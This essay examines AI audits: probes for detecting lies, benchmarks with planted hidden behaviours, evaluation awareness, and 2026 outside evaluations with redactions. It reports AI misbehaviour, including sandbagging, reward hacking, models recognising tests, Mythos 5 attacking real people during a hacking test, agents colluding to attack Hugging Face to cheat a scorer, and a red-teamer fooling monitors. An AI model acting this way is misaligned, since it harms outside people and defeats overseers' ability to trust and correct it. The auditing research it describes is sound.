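An auditor who can't see inside a model may be able to compensate by asking more questions or analysing the replies more thoroughly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests how far this works. A small neural network called a probe stands in for the auditor. It receives whatever the auditor is allowed to see and gives a verdict, such as "this reply is a lie".

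Goyal and colleagues varied access, data and computing power. The lowest level of access, $\ell$, is the model's output alone. Higher levels add logprobs (or, for a simple classifier, the raw score behind its yes-or-no decision), then the activations of each hidden layer in turn, starting with the one nearest the output. Data, $n$, is the number of queries or recorded replies, and computing power, $p$, is the number of adjustable weights in the probe. They trained probes 64 times for each combination, with different random choices each time, and compared the scores.

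Let $P(\ell, n, p)$ be the best score that any probe design reaches with those resources. A level curve joins all the combinations with the same score:

$$P(\ell, n, p) = c$$

If a curve runs from much access and few queries to little access and many queries, the auditor can substitute one for the other, and the slope shows how much of one replaces a given amount of the other. If the curve runs parallel to one resource's axis, more of that resource makes no difference.

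The simplest task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. A hiring program that shortlists 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women has a gap of 0.10. In symbols, with $a$ marking the group,

$$\Delta = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=0]\,\big|$$

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, and the probe estimated each gap using 4 to 100 queries. With the larger probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, but access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

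The reason is probably sampling error. If a classifier gives a positive result for half of each group, a simple estimate of the difference between the two groups' rates has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/50+0.25/50}=0.1$ with 50 people per group and 0.5 with two. Activations for the same few people do little to make up for a small sample. A regulator checking for discrimination therefore has a strong case for a generous query limit but a weak one for access to the internals of a company's model.

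The next task was to catch a company that cheats by answering an auditor's query about one applicant with the model's response to another. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers for this task. To make the cheating hard to notice, they replaced each query with a similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

They scored the probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe finds a randomly chosen manipulated response more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the yes-or-no answers, the probes scored about 0.50 however many queries they had. The raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average and the last hidden layer 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first, which is closest to the input, added 0.05. That makes about 0.69 with full access, so the probe still ranked nearly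 one pair in three the wrong way round. (The average includes probes with a single query per classifier, which did little better than guess.)

Cruder cheating was much easier to catch. When the researchers swapped in the nearest input that had the opposite answer, without matching the confidence, the raw scores were close to zero and revealed the manipulation almost every time. So the access an auditor needs depends on how carefully the company cheats, which the auditor can't know beforehand. The researchers also assumed that a company willing to swap the answer would hand over the activations that go with the swapped input. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers of activations is harder than flipping an answer, but they didn't test what happens when a company tries.

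### Detecting lies in language models

The third task is the closest to auditing a chatbot. Goyal and colleagues used recorded conversations with four open models (Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5), which have 24 to 72 billion weights. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, for instance that Bishkek is a city. In some conversations a hidden instruction tells the model to deceive, and in one of these Llama replied that Bishkek was a traditional dish. The probe receives the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

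The table gives the AUROC of the largest probe, averaged over the four models. Each row includes everything in the rows above it. The percentages give a layer's position, with 100 per cent at the output.

| What the probe can see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.698 | 0.863 |
| Logprobs | 0.727 | 0.904 |
| Hidden layer at 97% | 0.924 | 0.981 |
| Hidden layer at 95% | 0.934 | 0.984 |
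| Hidden layer at 90% | 0.936 | 0.986 |
| Hidden layer at 80% | 0.937 | 0.987 |
| Hidden layer at 60% | 0.942 | 0.993 |
| Hidden layer at 20% | 0.941 | 0.993 |

Nearly all the benefit of seeing inside the model came from a single layer close to the output. Extra transcripts helped most when the probe had no access to hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

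On Gemma, the probe scored 0.932 with 3,000 transcripts and logprobs, and 0.930 with 100 transcripts, logprobs and one hidden layer. For this model, adding one hidden layer therefore helped the probe about as much as adding 2,900 transcripts. A company that refused to show an auditor any activations could offer 30 times as much data instead.

The rate was very different for the other models:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layer | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
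|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 |

About 1,000 transcripts were enough to replace access to the hidden layer for Mistral, but 3,000 were far from enough for Qwen. If a regulator based an access rule on Mistral, auditors of Qwen would be badly equipped. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that finding how many transcripts a new model requires first takes full access to that model, so an auditor can't calculate the number while negotiating access.

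The scores probably exaggerate the value of hidden layers, because the auditor without them is very weak. Its probe gets only a compressed count of the words in each reply and eight numbers summarizing the logprobs. A person reading the text with an encyclopedia could catch almost all of these lies, for example by checking that Bishkek is a city. Hidden layers matter more when the auditor doesn't already know the truth, such as when a model describes its own abilities or intentions.

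The probe may also have learned to detect the instruction to lie rather than lying itself. The model had read that instruction, so its activations could carry traces of it. A probe that relied on those traces would do well in this test but fail on a model that lies unprompted. Goyal and colleagues raise this possibility, and their further tests are consistent with it. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds.

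In one of the other kinds of lie, which resembles sandbagging, a model changes its answer to a multiple-choice question about dangerous knowledge when the user announces a harmful purpose. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.57 and 0.56 with logprobs but 0.49 and 0.47 with all the hidden layers, which is no better than guessing. Activations were more useful when a model falsely denied knowing the answer. Going from text alone to full access raised the score from 0.63 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.41 to 0.68 for Mistral, though it barely helped with Llama. When the probe could see hidden layers, training it on more transcripts slightly lowered its average score on unfamiliar lies, perhaps because it became too specialised.

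Goyal and colleagues also cite a benchmark by Parrack and others in which deception probes with white-box access only weakly outperformed black-box ones. Activations can help detect lies, but a probe's result on an unfamiliar kind of lie is not proof.

Compressing the activations lowered scores only slightly on the original kind of lie, which is encouraging for companies worried about exposure. The four models' hidden layers are 5,120 to 8,192 numbers wide, but the probes received only 256 numbers per reply, made by averaging the activations and multiplying them by a fixed random matrix. A simple classifier using those 256 numbers from one layer, along with the text and logprobs, scored between 0.971 and 0.997 on those lies. With the complete layer, it scored between 0.994 and 1.000.

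Goyal and colleagues compressed each set of activations to 256 numbers to keep the probes small, but this could also help hide the model's width. The compressed data has a rank of at most 256 however wide the original layer is, so it can't reveal the width in the way that logprobs once did. The auditor would still have to trust the company to compute the numbers honestly, or be able to check them.

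### Finding a fault without knowing what to look for

In those experiments the auditor knows the question in advance. Auditors often have the harder job of finding out whether anything is wrong with a model at all. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this with a game in which four teams examined a language model with a hidden objective. The researchers had trained it to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues note that access to the weights and training data made this possible, while the team limited to the programming interface failed.

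This result supports deeper access, but only one team had restricted access, so differences in skill or luck could explain some of it. The game also doesn't show how much the weights helped, because the training data can be a strong clue on its own. A company might be able to let an auditor search the data without sharing activations, or share activations without opening the data, and the two would expose different secrets.

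The benchmark *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison on a much larger scale. The researchers planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One copy quietly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, producing 56 models in total.

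An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the auditor. It investigated each model, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. Its best results came from three black-box tools that change how it prompts the model. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without chat formatting. User sampling gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own. Prefilling forces the reply to begin with words the auditor chooses. None of the three helped when the agent had to write every prompt itself, but when a second AI model supplied a wide variety of prompts, success rose to 58.0 per cent with text completion, 53.2 per cent with user sampling and 51.6 per cent with prefilling.

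White-box tools did worse overall. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and received the milder training against confessing. But they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models that received the stronger version. One tool, which adjusts a model's activations to make it more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent. Models adjusted this way often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false reports.

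Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce false alarms, but here, as in the sandbagging game, it also produced false leads.

The averages hide large differences between individual models. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one group of these models, chat alone revealed the behaviour in 1 run out of 16. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognisable concepts, raised that to 8, because concepts related to regulation kept appearing and the agent then asked about it. A tool that describes activations in words raised it to 14. But prefilling and text completion, with varied prompts, each reached 15 without any access to the internals. For the model that flatters Anthropic's staff, no white-box tool helped, while user sampling succeeded in 15 runs out of 16 in one version and 14 in another. The model wrote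 messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence from the white-box tools. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder highlighted concepts about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to narrow this gap. Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their results may reflect the limits of a mediocre auditor more than what the activations contain.

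None of the three successful black-box tools works through a standard chat service, which accepts only a user's messages and always returns the assistant's next reply. A company could let auditors control the full text that the model receives without showing them any activations, logprobs or reasoning traces. Of the kinds of extra access discussed here, this seems to offer auditors the most benefit for the least exposure, although someone could misuse it to get around the model's safeguards.

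Such access would not be enough for the hardest cases, in which models had learned a behaviour from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confessing. In those cases, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Much of the advantage of text completion came from the models trained on documents, whose training suits them to continuing documents. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles a commercial model with an unintended fault.

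*Pando* (2026), another benchmark, addresses a common flaw in such comparisons, which is that a white-box tool may look useful only because the black-box auditor asked poor questions. It uses models trained to follow simple decision rules and controls whether each model explains its rule truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as every white-box method, but auditors worry most about models that don't explain themselves honestly.

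### The trouble with planted faults

Researchers plant faults so that they can check the auditor's findings against a known answer. A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research by Minder and others showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. Faults that emerge gradually during ordinary training may be more spread out. If so, the white-box tools came second in *AuditBench* despite an unrealistic advantage.

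Activations may still be useful to auditors of commercial models. The main *AuditBench* results come from one base model, and the researchers had to filter the output of their white-box tools heavily before the agent could use it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that the results of auditing games can vary greatly with how the target was trained, and that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage carries over to faults that arise naturally. Only the company that owns a closed model could repeat the comparison on it, by planting faults in a copy and inviting auditors to look for them with different levels of access.

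The language models in the lie-detection task and the main *AuditBench* tests also answer without first writing a long reasoning trace, so these experiments can't be used to measure how much auditors lose when a company gives them a summary of the trace instead of the original. A direct test would give three groups of auditors the same task. One group would see only the model's answers, another would also see summaries of its reasoning, and the third would see the answers and the raw traces. The test could use open models that write out their reasoning, and it would be fairly cheap.

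### Models that recognise tests

The strongest reason to think that traces and activations will change auditors' findings is that some models recognise when someone is testing them. AISI reported in December 2026 that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. AISI also found that models sometimes perform differently when someone is monitoring them, 凤凰网科技 reports.

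Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but a simple example shows how much damage it could do to an audit. Imagine a model that misbehaves on 1 per cent of tasks when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 96 per cent of tests, the auditor will see misbehaviour at a rate of

$$0.04 \times 0.01 = 0.0004$$

or once in 2,500 tests. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once, the auditor would need about 7,500 tests instead of 300.

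Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 tests and sees nothing wrong. From the model's actions alone, the auditor would conclude that it misbehaves less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. But if the traces show that the model suspected a test in 960 of the runs, only the other 40 are good evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and they rule out only rates above about 7 per cent. The traces reveal no misbehaviour, but they show that the clean result is much weaker evidence than it seemed.

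A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has, in which case only its activations could show it. Anthropic looked for such unwritten recognition in its own models, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results. An investigator with interpretability tools examined the records of automated tests, and a judge scored each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal signs of awareness were connected to a specific choice the model made. The share of records scoring 6 or more was 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

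The figures of 96 and 43 per cent come from different tests and measure different things, since considering a possibility is much weaker than acting on it. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even whether it makes the behaviour better or worse. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount Anthropic's safety test results. Outsiders can't make their own estimate because they don't have the model's activations.

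An auditor allowed to alter activations could also try to suppress the model's awareness of the test and see whether its behaviour changes. Hua and others studied this kind of steering in a 2025 paper. It aims to make models that recognise tests act as they would in ordinary use. The false confessions in *AuditBench* are a reason for caution, since a change in behaviour might come from the steering itself rather than from reduced awareness of the test. An auditor would want to compare the results with those of other adjustments of the same size.

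Traces can mislead auditors about test awareness too. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

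An auditor who believed the reasoning might have dismissed the attack as a harmless misunderstanding. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the trace describes the situation as simulated. They could judge how weak the excuse was only because they could read it, compare it with the facts and question the model separately.

Test awareness matters most in audits of how a model tends to behave, such as whether it would deceive its users or attack outside systems. In these audits, a company has the weakest case for offering more queries instead of traces and activations, because a model that detects the original tests will probably detect the extra ones too.

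## What outside evaluators were shown and what was redacted in 2026

When a company works with an outside evaluator, it decides separately what the evaluator may see and may publish. In 2026 the leading companies gave evaluators much more access, and METR saw raw reasoning traces, unreleased models and internal research data. The companies were more cautious about what evaluators could publish. In November METR published its conclusions about the pace of research at Anthropic but had to leave out most of the evidence it had found most informative.

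METR's *Updates* lists eight reviews, tests and evaluations of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and systems between March and November. Three larger reports bring the total to eleven, and the terms varied considerably.

### Four companies' internal models

For a pilot assessment covering 16 February to 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast each company was progressing. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, concludes that agents could plausibly have started a small one but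 could not have made it very hard to shut down.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that deep access let the group state this conclusion about the limits of the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

Part of the evidence came from details of the models' architecture, which companies guard closely. METR needed to know whether reading an agent's reasoning trace was a good way to catch it misbehaving. A standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so if a problem takes a long series of steps, each depending on the last, the model has to write some of them down. A model with a different design might carry the steps forward internally, where nobody could read them. The companies told METR enough about their architectures to rule this out for each company's best model at the time, and METR could publish that conclusion without describing any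 company's design. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. Those statements are harder for an outsider to check.

No company had the right to approve the public report, an arrangement METR calls an improvement on earlier ones, but each could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR acknowledges that it challenged few redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the conclusion applies to the group, and a customer or regulator can't tell from it which company had the weakest safeguards.

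Two narrower exercises tested the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. A METR employee and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Publishing an unpatched weakness would help attackers, so there is good reason to delay publication even when distillation is not a concern.

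### Testing one model before release

METR also tests individual models shortly before they go on sale. It published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and one of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Limits on publishing raw reasoning already existed in 2025, when METR did a similar evaluation of GPT-5. Sato listed three things that METR had redacted from that evaluation: some longer extracts from reasoning traces, details of a checklist of assurances, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions.

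The larger problem with these evaluations is that they cover only the model a company is about to release. METR's *Progress Report* argued that regular assessments of a whole company were more promising, and the July attack on Hugging Face supported this. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI says it never intended for production, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator with perfect access to GPT-5.6 Sol and complete freedom to publish would still not have examined the internal model.

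### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it.

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigate seven questions. The first six were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

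The agreement left out three topics that METR had earlier recommended for such investigations: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would do worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's inquiry, and the continued break-in to OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Anyone worried about the next incident would want to know about these topics, so the narrow scope probably hurt the public more than any redaction did.

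Within that scope, OpenAI was forthcoming. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises and started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. They already had some of these. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, all with raw reasoning traces, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

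The extra data corrected at least one misunderstanding. The team had thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage in one of their projects. On the third visit, they learned that it referred to an agent that had given the others hundreds of assignments.

The auditors couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they used the message board to check whether OpenAI had given them a complete set of transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Other auditors could use the same method, but it works only if the company has supplied a complete copy of the messages. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, although the agents themselves had altered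 small parts of about 7 per cent of them.

The investigators' biggest difficulty was time. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Three people reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.2 million words in six days, probably less than one of the longer transcripts. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. The same model had also taken part in the attack, so Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

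The team also couldn't query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers had no access either. The team could read what the agents had written, but it couldn't rerun a situation with one detail changed to find out why the agents had acted as they did. AISI was able to do this when it recreated Mythos 5's attack in simulations.

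OpenAI agreed in advance that the investigators could broadly describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. It allowed only thirty raw snippets of reasoning in the public report, while the private one had over a hundred. The investigators paraphrased other snippets and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

A paraphrase tells readers what the investigators think the agent meant, but gives them less to check that interpretation against. One agent's raw reasoning on finding the message board begins "OH MY GOD!", so readers can judge its tone themselves. In a paraphrase of another agent's reasoning, the investigators replaced the agent's own words with "Excitement". Paraphrasing hardly matters for establishing the sequence of events, because the messages and commands are evidence too. It matters more for deciding whether an agent knew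 it was doing something wrong, since the exact words may be the best evidence.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic showed METR more as the year went on. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using a version that included five passages missing from the public one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) still worked from a single internal document for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. By the time it appeared on 20 October, another METR team had been working inside Anthropic for over two months.

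METR's team at Anthropic, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked there from 12 August to 29 October and had around eight times as many working days as the investigators at OpenAI. It held about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, and figures on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and improving capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

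The team assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Most members thought Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. AP (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, omitting both the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

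Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the hidden items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

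Some conclusions are easier to check than others. METR was able to publish an analysis of a combined benchmark score, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. From these figures alone, readers could conclude that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled or that it had barely changed.

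METR also guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, or 1.5 times if AI's share were only half. The cause matters for predicting future progress, because a speed-up caused by AI could reinforce itself as the models improve, while one caused by hiring would be less likely to. Some of the evidence METR used to choose between these explanations is hidden, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the answer.

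In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that its full case is stronger than the part it could make public.

That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to interpret it. One trustworthy reader might have been enough to check a single decisive figure, but this evidence needs more scrutiny because a second group of experts could easily have interpreted it differently.

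In one case, METR's access improved the public record despite the redactions. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who had seen only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

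### What a redaction summary statement can assure

METR began each of these reports with a short redaction summary statement on whether the company had removed anything important. The table compares four of them.

| Work, with date of publication | The company's control over publication | METR's summary of the redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Could redact information about itself, or leave the project silently | No important redactions except those the report notes |
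| Hugging Face investigation, August | Could redact any non-public information | No important redactions except those the report notes |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Could redact any part, or veto the whole review | No redactions |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research, November | Could redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

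A clean statement means that, in METR's judgement, the report notes anything the company removed that would change the conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but a clean statement is still informative because METR showed in November that it is willing to publish an unwelcome one.

METR decides what counts as important, so a statement can be clean even when companies have removed a good deal. The Frontier Risk Report acknowledges that the companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, without affecting the statement. METR thought the conclusions stood without those details, but a sceptical reader might have needed them to be convinced.

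The statements also don't cover evidence that METR never saw, so the ones for the Hugging Face investigation would read the same whether the excluded topics were harmless or alarming. They don't cover changes of tone either. After feedback from OpenAI, the investigators corrected errors in their report and also edited its structure, emphasis and tone. They disclosed this, but readers can't compare the drafts.

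Perhaps the most serious gap is that a statement about redactions cannot cover a report that is never published. A company with a veto over publication could commission ten reviews and block the two most critical, and the other eight could each still carry a truthful statement that the company had redacted nothing. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. The Frontier Risk Report had a similar weakness. Any participant could withdraw without METR disclosing it, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left.

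METR could fix part of this by publicly listing each engagement when it begins. A company could still stop a report, but people would notice. METR would need companies to agree to this before they knew the results of the assessment, and some might refuse to take part.

### The argument over the terms

Critics mainly complain that the companies hold most of the power. A reader commenting on the Frontier Risk Report wrote that METR was doing important work, but that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Brinsa objects more narrowly that Anthropic controlled the evidence in the November assessment, although METR controlled its own methods and conclusions.

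METR accepts much of this. It says that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the Frontier Risk Report and how hard it pushed back on redactions. In November it added that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that a team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models.

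The defence of these terms is that stricter ones might have meant no investigation. Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware they might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. They stand by their conclusions and think the investigation set a strong precedent. The defence is reasonable in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI could have kept outsiders away altogether and it continued to share data after the first drafts exposed gaps.

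The same defence is less convincing when a company presents outside evaluation as public accountability. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced employee-like access for METR, Anthropic says it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore asks evaluators to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" on the public's behalf. Three weeks later, METR could share its conclusions but only a minority of its best evidence.

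According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR reported Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

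Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists may have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but should not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. They should be able to read the evidence and form their own view. This would also let them judge the evaluators, and make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time rule out perfect transparency. For instance, the Hugging Face investigators published their methods but not their prompts or code.

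The Hugging Face report did fairly well by that standard, but the November assessment did not, even though METR had far deeper access for it. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have been released otherwise, and he suggests that Congress should see the full version. That would at least let someone else check METR's judgement without showing the evidence to competitors.

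### Distillation or know-how

Very little of what the companies removed would have been useful for distillation. The table lists the redactions that METR describes in its two most important reports that each cover a single company. The last two columns are an assessment, since neither company explained every redaction.

| Redacted material | Use for training a student model | What a competitor might learn |
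|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: raw snippets of reasoning beyond the thirty | Almost none | How an unreleased model reasons, and perhaps hints about its training |
| OpenAI: part of an agent's name and some figures about the transcripts | None | Possibly the scale of the agents' work |
| OpenAI: some context on how it trained and used the research model | None | Training methods |
| Anthropic: intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress | None | Which kinds of improvement pay off, and by how much |
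| Anthropic: details of bottlenecks and forecasts | None | Where to invest, and which obstacles to expect |

The snippets are the only item that a distiller could train on. Most published snippets are a sentence or two long. At 40 tokens each, a hundred would total about 4,000 tokens, less than a single DeepSeek-R1 trace on the maths problems that Zhang and colleagues used. Even if METR had published a hundred snippets in each of its eleven reports, a distiller would have gained the equivalent of about seven such traces, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues needed a thousand traces for a small experiment.

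OpenAI may have set a fixed limit to save time, since someone has to check every raw snippet for secrets before publication. Thirty snippets take less time to check than a hundred, but the check is still a way of protecting know-how.

OpenAI showed the investigators far more in private. Even if the 1,300 transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, they would total 1.3 billion, as much text as about 200,000 of those DeepSeek-R1 traces, and would have been useful to a distiller. OpenAI let three outsiders analyse all of this on its premises, so it evidently thought it could manage the risk of distillation there, although it was much more cautious about a few thousand tokens in a public report.

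Anthropic also appears to have made its November redactions to protect know-how rather than its models' outputs. It said it was worried about helping other developers go faster. Keeping the redacted evidence from less careful rivals may be safer, but the public would learn from the same evidence how soon AI might take over most of Anthropic's research. Anthropic alone decided which consideration mattered more.

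Limiting how much an auditor can copy doesn't protect know-how, so someone has to judge each passage. Under the 2026 terms, the company made the final decision.

Secrecy about know-how can also hold back safety work at other companies. Cotra points out that competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details privately, so they learn about each other's safety practices mainly from what is public. The context that OpenAI removed about its research model might have helped a rival build a more persistent agent, but it might also have helped a rival avoid building one that attacks other companies.

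## Structured access and secure computing environments

Some researchers think the conflict between companies and auditors is largely an engineering problem. Auditors can often get the answers they need about a model without holding a copy of it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, look for ways to make such audits of general-purpose AI (GPAI) secure. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, conclude that companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as decisive excuses for refusing access to outside researchers.

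Under this approach, called structured access, an auditor can run defined operations on a model but can't take it away. Charnock and colleagues cite proposals by Shevlane in 2022 and by Bucknall and Trager in 2023. Structured access works best for weights, because an auditor rarely needs to possess them. It works badly when the answer to the auditor's question is itself the secret. For example, no interface would have let METR publish Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress without revealing them to Anthropic's rivals.

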